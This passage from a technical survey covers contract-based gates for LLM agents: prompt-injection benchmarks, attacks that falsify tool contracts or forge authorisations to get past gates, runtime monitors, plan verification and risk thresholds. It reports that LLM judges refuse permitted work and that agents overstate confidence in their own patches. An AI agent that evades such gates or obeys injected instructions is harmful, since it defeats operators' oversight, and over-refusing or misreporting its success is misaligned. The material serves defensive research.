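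Liao and colleagues compared compiled contracts with reference contracts written and checked by two people, for the 97 user tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test LogAct. They found no material difference in 86 cases. Six were equivalent in effect, five were stricter than necessary, and none was looser. The BIND rules were relatively weak, with an accuracy of 81% to 83% in three of the four environments. The static analysis accepted all 97 drafts, so this experiment doesn't show how well it catches bad ones.

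None of AgentDojo's 949 attack cases succeeded against the full system, compared with 9.64% against an undefended agent. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 85.3% to 80.7%, and the average task took about a third longer. When Liao and colleagues removed only the compiled contract, there were still no successful attacks, but the share of runs that violated the task's structured requirements rose from 0% to 64%.

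On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the attack success rate fell from 85% to zero. The attacks in that benchmark add malicious tools while the agent is running. TraceGrant had frozen its list of tools beforehand, which probably explains much of the result.

A harder test used 100 attacks designed with full knowledge of the defence, and two succeeded. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker had changed the payment details in the bill. The contract named the bill as the source of those details, so the payment passed every check. In the other, the user had asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The contract had rules for the transaction and the amount but none for the recipient, which was an optional argument of the payment tool, so it allowed a payment to the attacker's account. Liao and colleagues conclude that a contract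 must name a source for every argument of this kind, including optional ones. Comparing a contract with a handwritten one won't reveal a clause that is missing from both.

On a shared channel, a contract compiled from a user's request can also omit limits that protect shared resources. A user who asks to "save power tonight" may not know about B's 95-unit limit and has no reason to mention it, so the compiler gets no information about it. The operator should write the clauses that set such limits, and a compiled contract should only be able to narrow what those clauses allow.

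### False entries in a tool's contract

The gate worked correctly but let the altered bill through because it relied on a false fact. A contract that describes a tool can also be false. Iyer and Babu built Risk-Aware Causal Gating, a gate that depends on such contracts, and then studied how false information could defeat it.

Their gate acts earlier than the one in the cell example. It controls which tools the planner can see at each step, so the planner cannot propose an action whose tool is hidden. This works only if the surrounding software refuses calls to hidden tools. Each tool has a contract with its preconditions, its effects, its cost, a risk tier, and the authorisation required before a risky tool becomes visible. For the cell network, the contracts might look like this:

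| Tool | Needs | Produces | Risk | Authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read B's load | Nothing | Fresh reading | Low | None |
| Check B's capacity | Fresh reading | Capacity confirmed | Low | None |
| Move A's load to B | Fresh reading | A empty | High | Capacity confirmed |
| Put A to sleep | A empty | A asleep | Medium | Capacity confirmed |

If the goal is to have A asleep, the gate looks for the chain of tools with the lowest total weight that leads there from the current state, with extra weight for risky tools. It shows the planner only the next tool in the chain, which at first is the load reading. The move comes next, but it is high-risk and nobody has confirmed B's capacity, so the gate hides it and shows the capacity check, which can supply the missing authorisation. After the check, the gate shows the move, and then the command that puts A to sleep. If no trusted tool can supply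 an authorisation, the gate shows no risky tool and asks a person for help.

Iyer and Babu tested this on their own synthetic benchmark, with simulated tools and a scripted agent that obeyed every injected instruction it could. Attacks that tried to trigger a high-risk tool always succeeded when all tools were visible. They succeeded in 25% of trials when the gate checked only preconditions and effects, and in none when it also checked risk and authorisation. Tests with seven commercially hosted models gave the same 25% and 0% success rates. The 25% reflects the test's design, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut.

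When injected text could forge the authorisation, attack success rose back to 25%. Only trusted steps, such as user confirmation, should be able to set the facts that the contract checks. In the cell network, a channel message saying "B has room" must not count as a capacity check.

*The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) examines what happens when an attacker falsifies the tool contracts. Suppose the planner's task is only to write a report on cell loads, and an attacker wants it to move load. Relabelling the move as low-risk fails because moving load contributes nothing to a report, so the gate never selects the tool or checks its risk label. Deleting the authorisation requirement fails for the same reason. In the benchmark, neither change worked on its own against any of the targets.

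False preconditions and effects are far more harmful. If the contract lists no preconditions for the move and gives a finished report as its effect, the move becomes the shortest route to the goal. If its risk label is also lowered, the gate presents it to the planner as the next step. This combination succeeded against every core high-risk tool in the benchmark. Raising the gate's penalty for risk did not help, because the forged tool no longer counted as risky.

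Iyer and Babu acknowledge that relabelling a dangerous tool fails only when the task doesn't use that tool. The energy-saving agent in the cell network has to move load every night, so a false "low" label on that action would be enough to skip the capacity check.

Two other kinds of falsehood can open the gate. A validly signed contract may state that its tool supplies an authorisation that the tool has no right to supply. Or the tool may do something when it runs that its otherwise accurate contract leaves out. Iyer and Babu's proposed defence, ContractGuard, places three checks between the tool registry and the gate.

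- It checks who signed each contract. If the signer is unknown, it uses a trusted copy of the contract instead, or drops the tool if there is no such copy. This does not catch a false entry under a trusted signature.
- It compares the preconditions, effects, risk tier and authorisation with the trusted copy, and restores any that differ. This does not catch a tool that behaves differently from its contract.
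- It compares what the tool produced at runtime with its declared effects, and discards anything undeclared.

Iyer and Babu then tried every change to the contracts that their model of the attacker allowed. This exposed a flaw in an earlier version that checked only signatures. An attacker could keep a trusted signature and empty the authorisation field. With all three checks in place, no attack succeeded, and contracts without false entries worked as before. The result was the same with six hosted models.

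The zero applies to the attacks in the paper's model, on a symbolic benchmark where a tool's effect is an entry in a list. Discarding an undeclared effect in the benchmark stops it from counting as an authorisation, but in a real network it would not move load back after a transfer. The defence also depends on the trusted copy being correct. If an engineer mislabelled the move as low-risk before signing, ContractGuard would keep restoring the wrong label.

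### Missing, contradictory and uncheckable clauses

A reviewer has to look for the author's own mistakes, which signatures cannot reveal. For missing clauses:

- List every argument of every tool in scope, including the optional ones, and find the clause that limits each. TraceGrant's rent payment failed for lack of one such clause.
- Besides the write paths, list whatever else changes a protected quantity, such as the people making calls through B, and find the clause that allows for it.
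- Give every clause a fallback for before release and another for after it, and check that both do something. By default, Bhardwaj's software only reports a broken soft rule, and corrects nothing until somebody writes the corrective step.
- Don't treat a high compliance score as a sign that the contract is complete. When Bhardwaj removed the soft rules and their recovery steps, GPT-5.2's overall reliability score rose from 0.949 to 0.975, because it had fewer rules to break.

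For contradictory clauses:

- Write one plan that passes the whole contract. If nobody can, some clauses conflict. A risk estimate that takes 40 seconds to compute, for example, will always outlast a 30-second snapshot.
- For each clause, write a plan that fails only that clause. If this proves impossible, the clause may duplicate another.
- Compare contracts that protect the same resource. Bhardwaj requires, for agents that work in sequence, that no action one contract allows is forbidden by the next, and that one agent's recovery leaves the next agent's preconditions true. If a maintenance agent assumes that A is asleep, the fallback of waking A breaks that assumption.

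For uncheckable clauses:

- Name the component that supplies each value and everyone who can alter it. A clause in Bhardwaj's format can require a tone score of at least 0.7, but the gate can check it only if a separate classifier computes the score. "Callers must not notice" needs a measurable substitute, such as a rate of dropped calls.
- Feed the gate a false value. Let B's meter report 70 units when the true load is 80. The cell contract passes the plan at a projected 90, and B ends up at 100. To catch this, the author would have to add a clause that compares the meter with an independent measurement, such as the number of phones connected to B.

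## Checking a proposed plan against the contract

A gate can check a single command, follow the sequence of commands as the agent issues them, examine a whole plan before it starts, or require a mathematical proof for every command. The stronger checks take more work to set up, and all four depend on the contract being right.

### Schema and rule checks

A schema check tests the form of a command. For example, a command to move load must have a source cell, a target cell and a numeric amount. A rule check tests the values, such as whether the amount is at most 20 units. Both checks are almost instant, give the same answer every time, and catch common LLM mistakes such as an invented cell name.

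They miss plans in which every command is acceptable but the sequence is not. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, list four examples:

- The agent pays a refund before checking the refund policy.
- It edits a file after a money-laundering check should have frozen it.
- It makes three transfers when the limit is two.
- It reads untrusted text and then sends something without asking for confirmation.

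Each of these calls also occurs in some permitted sequence, so a test applied to one call at a time has to allow it. In the cell network, an agent could move load before the capacity check, or move 10 units three times, and still pass the same kind of test.

### Monitoring a running trace

A trace is the ordered record of an agent's actions in one session, including what each tool returned. ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, compares each proposed tool call with the trace so far, before the tool runs. Its basic tests are facts that a program can read directly, such as which tool the agent called, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how often the agent has used a tool. Linear temporal logic combines these facts into requirements on the whole sequence, using four operators:

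- *next p*: p holds at the next action.
- *eventually p*: p holds now or at some later action.
- *always p*: p holds now and at every later action.
- *p until q*: q holds now or later, and p holds at every action before that.

The original logic describes sequences that never end. ContrAgent uses a version for finite traces, because an agent's session does end.

A contract's assumption and guarantee are both formulas of this kind. Software turns each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads one event at a time and changes state. After every event, the contract has one of three verdicts:

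- **IDLE**: the assumption has failed, and no later event can repair it.
- **FAIL**: the guarantee has failed beyond repair, and the assumption has not.
- **ACTIVE**: neither has failed beyond repair.

Suppose the operator wants every sleep request to be eventually confirmed, and counts a status check that returns "asleep" as confirmation. The guarantee is *always (sleep requested → eventually sleep confirmed)*, and the contract makes no assumption. A short session might look like this:

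| Event | Confirmation pending? | Verdict after the event | Verdict if the session ended here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent reads B's load | No | ACTIVE | ACTIVE (guarantee met) |
| 2. Agent requests sleep for A | Yes | ACTIVE | FAIL |
| 3. Status check: A is still awake | Yes | ACTIVE | FAIL |
| 4. Status check: A is asleep | No | ACTIVE | ACTIVE (guarantee met) |
| 5. A has woken, and the agent requests sleep again | Yes | ACTIVE | FAIL |

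The monitor can't give a final verdict until the session ends. After event 2 the confirmation could still arrive, so the monitor can't report a permanent failure. After event 4 it can't report permanent success, because the agent may send another request, as it does at event 5. A radio agent may run for months, so the operator would have to define when a session ends, such as six o'clock every morning.

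An open verdict does not make the gate block any action. ContrAgent reminds the agent of pending obligations when the session ends, but by then cell A may have spent hours in an unknown state. A builder can avoid this by turning the obligation into a rule that a specific action would break. The contract might require a status check as the very next action after a sleep request, so ContrAgent would reject any other proposal. Or it might forbid further load moves until the confirmation arrives. A limit in seconds is harder to enforce because the logic counts actions. ContrAgent can read a clock only when an event occurs, so an agent that stops acting never triggers the check.

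The formula also doesn't tie a confirmation to a particular cell. If the agent requests sleep for two cells and then confirms one, that confirmation satisfies the guarantee for both requests. To prevent this, the author has to write a separate clause for each cell.

In logic, a contract whose assumption has failed is satisfied whatever the agent does. If the contract assumes a working meter and the meter breaks, a gate that followed this rule would let everything through. ContrAgent also rejects events that permanently violate an assumption. It can withhold a tool result that does so, but this doesn't undo what the tool has already done.

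### How well ContrAgent worked

The only live test used SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks in seven domains, each with a written operating procedure. Xiao and colleagues ran 40 tasks per domain with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. In the table, success is the share of permitted tasks the agent completed, and safety is the share of forbidden tasks that were blocked.

| Condition | Success | Safety | Median extra time per task |
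|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second LLM judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The prompt and the LLM judge were safe largely because they refused permitted work. For tasks with ten or more constraints, success with the prompt fell to 18%. With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt's safety dropped from 94% to 45%, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98%. ContrAgent's success rate still fell from 90% to 68%, because a gate can block a weak planner's harmful plans without improving its planning.

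Despite the 98%, the contracts left many violations uncovered. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe ones. For recorded runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, they caught only 55%. Xiao and colleagues traced the misses to violations that no contract covered. False alarms were rare, at under 1% of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

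The test on AgentDojo, the benchmark with planted attacker instructions, replayed old runs to check where ContrAgent would have stepped in. Across 22 models, the attack success rate fell from 18.0% to 5.3%. The contracts took each task's legitimate targets partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment would not have. A variant that reached 1.7% was scored on the same attacks it had learned its rules from. Of the attacks it missed, 82% involved no malicious tool call.

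τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, shows how much a violation count depends on the choice of rules. Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which all four attempts also followed the written policy. Almost all of this came from one rule, which forbids writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks that Claude completed four times without a violation rose from zero to 59%, 26% and 19% in the three domains. An operator would want to know which rules an agent broke before acting on such a score.

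Xiao and Liu are affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose open-source software was the starting point for ContrAgent, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

### Verifying the whole plan before it starts

A monitor detects a problem only when the agent is about to cause it. By then the agent may have moved 20 units to B and be unable to finish. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the planner first writes its whole plan in a small formal language with steps, branches and tool calls. The program verifier Dafny then checks every path through the plan before the agent calls any tool.

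In that style, a plan for cell A might be:

1. Read B's load and store it as *load*.
2. If *load* + 20 ≤ 95, go to step 3. Otherwise stop.
3. Move 20 units from A to B.
4. Put A to sleep.

Soteria checks a plan for three properties. Every tool call must meet the tool's precondition, the plan must never get stuck, and every path must obey the policy rules. For the precondition, the verifier collects everything it knows at a given step into a formula Σ. If a branch with condition g leads to a call with precondition P, the verifier has to prove

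Σ ∧ g ⇒ P

Suppose the move tool requires that *load* plus the amount moved is at most 95. The branch in step 2 ensures this for a move of 20 units, so the call passes. If the plan left out "otherwise stop", a reading of 80 would leave it with no next step, and the progress check would fail. If the policy requires a capacity check before every move, the plan fails the policy check because no path to step 3 contains one. Soteria sends the failure back to the planner, which may try again up to eight times in the main experiments.

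Static verification can also catch the open obligation from the sleep example. The verifier rejects any plan with a path that requests sleep and finishes without a confirmation, so it finds the defect before A receives a command. The result applies only to agents that follow the plan. It also relies on the value of *load* that the agent read in step 1, which callers may have increased since.

### Staging a call and then committing it

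A plan refers to values by name, such as "the amount on A", and the agent learns the actual values as it goes. Soteria therefore checks again at runtime, in an order worth copying:

1. The LLM proposes a call, for example to move 20 units from A to B.
2. Soteria stages the call. It holds the tool name and the resolved arguments in a pending slot, and nothing has happened to the network yet.
3. A monitor adds the pending call to a tentative copy of the trace and tests the relevant policy rules. If one fails, Soteria clears the slot and tells the LLM why.
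4. If the call passes, Soteria commits it and the tool runs.
5. The monitor checks the result against the tool's postcondition and adds the completed call to the trace.

In this default mode, the agent may deviate from its plan as long as it breaks no rule. For example, it can do an unrelated lookup if a customer asks for one halfway through a cancellation. A strict mode accepts only calls that the verified plan allows at the current step. Strict mode also requires the plan to be fully verified before it runs, while the default mode can run a partially verified plan and rely on the monitor for the rest.

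In Soteria, commitment and execution happen at the same time. On a shared channel, commitment happens earlier, at release, so a builder would have to finish step 3 before release.

If a result violates the tool's postcondition, Soteria aborts the run, because the plan's verification relied on that postcondition and no longer covers the remaining steps. If the agent asks for 20 units and the tool reports that it moved 25, B is now at 95 with no margin left, and aborting doesn't return the extra five units. The contract's fallback has to cover this state too.

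After a timeout, Soteria returns the error to the LLM, which may try again. If the network carried out the move before the connection dropped, a second attempt would move the load again. Before allowing a retry, a gate for cell B should take a fresh reading or give each move an identifier that the network accepts only once.

### What Soteria's results show

He et al. tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench and from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks that use files and other software. Soteria had no rule violations. The other methods had violations in every combination of model and benchmark, and at best 93% of their runs were free of them.

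The monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the score counts, so the zero is less surprising than it looks. He and colleagues also corrected wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. The experiment shows that enforcement worked for the final set of rules, but it does not show how many rules a first draft would have missed.

Soteria also raised the share of tasks that agents completed without a violation. With Claude Opus 4.6, that share reached 88% on the airline tasks and 90% on the retail tasks, compared with 56% and 47% for the best alternative. The margin was smaller with GPT-5.4-mini. In five repeated airline runs with planning retries reduced to three, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, a rule-based monitor, averaged 48.0%, and their confidence intervals overlapped.

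He and colleagues conclude that agents can be made safer without becoming less useful, but the Toolathlon results don't fully support this. Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks without a guardrail and 18.6% with Soteria. Soteria does better only if tasks with violations don't count as successes, since the unguarded agent completed 11.6% without a violation. Soteria also raised the cost of the airline tasks with Opus 4.6, from $0.32 per task without a guardrail to $0.80.

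The runtime monitor accounts for most of the reduction in violations. On the airline tasks, verifying plans without the monitor reduced violations only from 13 to 10 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 27 to 24 for Gemini 3 Flash. Adding the monitor, along with reusable verified sub-plans, reduced violations to zero for both models. For a builder who has time to implement only plan verification or the monitor, the monitor is the better place to start.

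The comparison is also an outside test of Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts, although a competing team ran it. On the airline tasks, his framework raised the share of violation-free runs from 64% to 90% with GPT-5.4-mini, but with Gemini 3 Flash the share fell from 58% to 54%.

### A proof for each call

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires the agent to supply, with every tool call, a formal proof that the call keeps the contract, whatever the tool returns and whatever the agent can't see. A gate called the Airlock uses the contract, the models of the tools and the information the agent has to work out what must be proved. It then checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is correct. A proof may be hard to find but easy to check, so the agent does the harder work, and it doesn't have to be trusted because the gate checks the result.

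For cell B, suppose the reading is 70 and the tool model allows callers to add up to 3 units while the move is under way. If m is the load moved so far and c is the load added by callers, the agent has to prove

70 + m + c ≤ 95 for every m from 0 to 20 and every c from 0 to 3

The largest possible sum is 93, so the proof is easy. If callers could add as many as 6 units, the sum could reach 96, so the statement would be false and could not be proved. The agent could still propose to move 19 units, which brings the maximum to exactly 95. Because the contract states the limit on B and the agent finds an action that respects it, nobody has to write a rule that limits moves to 19 units on busy evenings.

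Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the method with a travel contract. A family's agent hires an agency's agent to book three nights and obtain a visa. Spending may not exceed 2,000 euros, every hotel must have a rating of at least 7, and the passport may go only to the consulate. When the agency's agent tries to book a partner hotel that has no rating yet, the Airlock rejects the call. The hotel is then rated 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. Later, the agent receives an email with instructions to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock rejects that call too. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the bribe or the planted instruction, because neither call has a valid proof.

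The framework offers two guarantees. Under the commitment guarantee, the contract's clauses hold at every instant, including while a call is running, even if the agent is malicious. Under the completion guarantee, the Airlock holds 300 euros and releases the money to the agency only after the agent proves that it has booked the nights and obtained the visa. The family can't withhold the payment at that point. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the family gets a refund. The framework doesn't guarantee that the agent will manage to arrange the trip.

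### What Lean proves and what people must trust

The agent writes its proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a small program can check. For a single call, the check establishes that the clauses follow from the contract, the tool models and the recorded facts. Ciliberto and colleagues also prove the two guarantees as theorems about the framework and publish a mechanisation in Lean 4, with code. A reviewer should check which theorems and assumptions the Lean files contain, because machine-checked theorems and arguments on paper give different levels of assurance.

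Several things remain a matter of trust:

- **The tool models.** If callers can in fact add 10 units during a move, a flawless proof based on a maximum of 3 will still let B overload. A false entry in a tool's contract does the same damage here as it does to simpler gates.
- **The Airlock.** Its software and proof checker have to work, and the agent must have no other route to the tools. The parties can verify which build is running before they sign.
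- **The wording.** The Airlock enforces what the contract says, even if the parties meant something else.
- **Judgements that no formula captures.** The parties name an "expert" for these, such as a particular LLM with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as true.

The load on B also changes between calls, when the agent doesn't have to prove anything. The Airlock then has to keep the clauses true by itself. In the cell network, this would require a controller that can wake A in time.

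The paper develops the method for one agent under one contract, which is a serious restriction on a shared channel. The method would treat the second radio agent as part of the environment. If the model allows that agent to add its 10 units at any moment, the possible load is 70 + 20 + 3 + 10 = 103, and the energy-saving agent can't prove its move is safe. If the model leaves the second agent out, the proof succeeds and B may overload. A builder would still need a gate that counts both agents' approved plans. The paper supports the method mainly with theorems and worked examples, so we don't yet know how often a working agent would fail to find a proof for a safe action.

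### Can an LLM check another LLM's plan?

The simplest gate to build is a second LLM with the contract in its prompt. Its critics have a mathematical argument. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat a group of planners, critics and reviewers as one network that receives information and ends in a decision. Let S be all the information that enters from outside, Y the correct answer, A the network's decision, and ℓ the loss from a wrong decision. Let V(S; ℓ) be the lowest average loss that any decision rule can achieve with S. Then

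E[ℓ(A, Y)] ≥ V(S; ℓ)

where E denotes the average. The proof is short. Every internal message derives from S, perhaps with some randomness that has nothing to do with Y. An ideal decision-maker who has S could simulate the whole network, so it can't do worse than the network does. A critic that only rereads the same material leaves the limit where it was. A new outside signal, such as the result of an executable test, can lower it.

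For cell B, a second LLM therefore can't tell from the same reading that the meter is wrong, but the independent phone count could reveal it.

The theorem compares the network with an ideal decision-maker, and an LLM planner isn't one. If the planner adds 70 and 20 and gets 80, a second LLM may well notice the error, even though it has no new information. The theorem's limit still applies, because an ideal decision-maker would not have made the mistake. We need experiments to find out whether LLM reviewers catch more errors than they introduce.

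Ao and colleagues' experiments don't settle this question. They passed 200 multiple-choice questions along chains of LLMs. GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.7% correctly alone, 43.5% in a chain of three and 22.5% in a chain of five, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. But only the first model saw the question, and it was told to analyse the question without answering it. Each later model saw only the previous message. The drop therefore measures what gets lost in retelling, whereas a checker at a gate can read the contract and the proposal directly. In practice, the checker should be given the original evidence rather than the planner's summary.

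A second experiment supports the claim about outside signals. On questions about fictional entities, accuracy was 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one.

Other work suggests that extra agents can help when models are imperfect. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result but calls it a sanity check, since people divide work among models mainly because one model can't take in everything at once. *LLM Agents for Deliberative Collaboration* (2026) compared a single agent that had all the observations with a group that had the same observations and could discuss them. The group did significantly better with GLM-4.7 and GPT-4.1-mini, but the gap was smaller with GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes another team's experiments, in which the single agent's advantage reversed once its context was heavily corrupted.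 A second reader seems to have more errors to catch when models are weaker or inputs are messier.

The Soteria experiments tested LLM checking at a gate fairly directly. In one comparison method, NeMo Guardrails, the agent's own model also judged each proposed call against the full policy. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, there were 11 violations both with and without the judge. With GPT-5.4-mini on Toolathlon, the judge cut violations from 42 to 16, but the share of completed tasks also fell, from 11.6% to 4.7%. A second check by the same model can therefore reduce violations, but not reliably, and it may also block useful work.

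There is little reason to use an LLM to check a limit such as 95 units, because arithmetic is faster and gives the same answer every time. LLM checks are useful for requirements that nobody can reduce to tool names, arguments and counts. On R-Judge, a set of 571 agent records that people had labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent found 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its alarms were correct, which put it ahead of GPT-4o as a judge. The records it missed were unsafe because of their meaning, and their tool calls contained nothing a rule could catch. AgentAuditor, an LLM judge that consults a memory of earlier cases, did better than ContrAgent overall. LogAct's LLM voter was also useful because it approved legitimate work that fixed rules had blocked.

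Ciliberto and colleagues' expert suggests how to include an LLM without giving it control of the gate. The LLM answers one narrow question under a fixed prompt, the system records the answer, and a fixed rule determines what follows. Suppose an engineer leaves a note asking the agents to "keep plenty of room for the concert by the river". No clause about B's load covers this request, but an LLM can judge whether tonight's plan conflicts with the note, and a rule can hold the plan if the LLM finds a conflict. If the LLM misses a conflict, concert-goers may get poor service, but the arithmetic check still keeps the projected load on B at or below 95. That protection would disappear if the gate let the LLM's approval override the load limit.

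## Setting the risk threshold for one commitment

The contract for the two cells uses 1% as a placeholder for the highest acceptable chance that B exceeds 95 while A sleeps. To choose the actual limit, the operator has to know how much harm an overload would do and how far to trust the estimate.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose putting A to sleep saves 2 units of money compared with leaving it awake, and an overload costs 200. If p is the probability of an overload, the plan gains 2 − 200p on average over the fallback. This is positive only if p is below 2/200, or 1%, so the gate should approve the plan only when the risk is below that limit. If an overload cost 20 units, the limit would be 10%.

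DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the same rule for an agent that can either act on its own prediction or escalate to a person. If escalating costs c_ℓ and a wrong action costs c_w, the agent should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. With costs of 2 and 200, the threshold is 99%. They also prove that a constant bias in the agent's estimate raises the expected cost. In this example, an agent that overstates its chances by five percentage points would act when its true probability of being right is 94%, accepting an expected loss of 12 to avoid an escalation cost of 2.

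This rule assumes that the person never makes a mistake. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) studies a junior agent that can pass a task to a senior one, where either can make mistakes. At its last step, the junior agent should escalate if its own probability of being right is below q − γ/L, where q is the probability that the senior agent is right, γ is the loss from escalating, and L is the loss from an error. If an engineer who reviews sleep plans lets an overload through in 0.5% of cases, the threshold falls from 99% to 98.5%, and the gate can accept a risk of up to 1.5%.

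### Why the planner's stated confidence won't do

The easiest way to get p is to ask the planner. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this with three models on 100 software tasks. One agent wrote a patch, and another agent running on the same model reviewed it and estimated the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73%, but only 35% of its patches worked. Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 77%, and 22% of its patches worked. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 61% and 27%.

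The confidence that newer models report is still unreliable. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering, GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90–100% confidence for almost all its answers, but the audited models were right far less than 90% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

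A gate can use past cases to correct a model's average estimate. If plans that the model rated at 90% succeeded 40% of the time, the gate can treat its 90% as 40%. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's estimates this way with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to observed success, and the average calibration error fell to 0.01. But Platt scaling doesn't help a model tell good patches from bad ones. Given a working patch and a failing one, GPT's review gave the working patch the higher estimate only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After correction, most of its patches would get an estimate near 35%, and a gate with a 99% threshold would reject them all.

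The operator also should not let the planner choose the threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and recorded when each escalated. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so at 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended thinking raised it to 78.8%. A gate can compare two numbers without such instructions or extended thinking, so the comparison belongs in ordinary code.

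### A threshold from 19 past cases

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past cases with known outcomes, and it works even if the underlying score is crude. It requires the past cases and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them would have been equally likely. This condition would fail if the past cases came from a quiet August and the new one came during a festival.

Suppose the operator has records from 19 evenings for which engineers later determined B's true load. The score for each evening is the gap between the meter reading and the true load. The operator wants a margin that covers the gap on a new evening with 90% probability, so the permitted error rate α is 0.1.

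1. Sort the 19 gaps from smallest to largest.
2. Calculate (19 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 18.
3. Use the 18th smallest gap as the threshold.

If the 18th smallest gap is 4 units, a reading of 70 means that the gate must allow for any load from 66 to 74. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the general form of the proof, which relies on counting ranks. The new evening brings the number of gaps to 20, and its gap is equally likely to take any of the 20 ranks. The probability that it takes one of the lowest 18 ranks, and so is no larger than the 18th smallest old gap, is 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

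Nineteen cases are too few for a 1% target (α = 0.01), which needs at least 99. With 19 cases, the calculation in step 2 gives 19.8, which rounds up to 20, but there are only 19 gaps. The threshold is then infinite, so the gate has to treat every load as possible.

The 90% is also an average over the sets of 19 evenings that the operator might have collected. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of coverage for one fixed set, here a Beta distribution with parameters 18 and 2. About one set in 12 would give coverage below 80%, and the operator cannot tell from the 19 evenings whether theirs is one of them. With 2,000 evenings, the coverage would typically be within a percentage point of 90%.

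### How SafeCommit decides

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) uses this kind of calibration in a gate for agents that act on stored memories, which may be out of date, contradictory or planted by an attacker. The gate keeps a set of plausible states of the world instead of estimating one probability, and approves an action only if it is safe in all of them.

In the cell network, with a meter reading of 70, the gate would work as follows.

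1. It lists the states that could make a difference to safety. Perhaps the reading is right. Perhaps the meter has stuck and B really carries 80. Or perhaps the second agent has 10 units on the way, which will bring B to 80.
2. It removes any state that contradicts hard evidence, such as a log entry showing that the second agent is switched off.
3. It scores how badly each remaining state fits the evidence, considering the age and source of each record and any conflict with current readings. It drops the states that score above a conformal threshold.
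4. It consults a safety map, a separate set of rules that determines which actions are safe in which states.
5. It approves an action that is safe in every state still on the list.

If all three states survive, moving 20 units is not acceptable, because B would end at 90 in one state and at 100 in the others. Moving 15 units is acceptable, since B would end at 85 or 95, though A would have to stay awake with its last 5. The gate needs more evidence to approve the full move. It can get this from a probe, a check that uses few resources and has few side effects, and it gives priority to probes likely to rule out the states blocking approval. Counting the phones on B would test the meter, and reading the shared log would show whether the second agent has a move under way, but asking the planner whether it is sure would do neither.

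The calibration cases are past decisions whose true state is known. For each one, the gate records the score it would have given the true state, then sets the threshold from these scores as in the 19-case example. With enough exchangeable cases, the retained set W contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α.

An approved action is safe in every state in W, so it is safe if the true state is in W. An unsafe commit can therefore happen only when the true state is missing from W, which has a probability of at most α.

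The proof assumes that the safety map is correct and that coverage still holds when the gate commits, after any probes. A probe that is always accurate can't remove the true state, but a faulty phone count could. The implementation can also miss the coverage target. When there are too few cases to reach it, Akewar and Ranjan's formula uses the largest available score instead of an infinite threshold. With 19 cases and α = 0.01, this gives only 95% coverage when the operator asked for 99%.

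### When the true state is not on the list

Calibration can't restore a state that nobody proposed. Let β be the probability that the true state is missing from the initial list. If it is on the list, which has a probability of 1 − β, the conformal threshold wrongly removes it with a probability of at most α. Adding the two ways to lose it gives

P(unsafe commit) ≤ β + (1 − β)α

For α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, the bound is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.05 = 0.0785, or 7.85%. Lowering α cannot bring the bound below the 3% from β, so an operator cannot use it to guarantee a risk of 1% or less, however many calibration cases there are.

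The list for cell B has such a gap. The meter might be stuck *and* the second agent might have 10 units on the way, which would bring B to 90. The 15-unit move, which was safe in all three listed states, would then take B to 105.

### The guarantee covers all cases, not each commit

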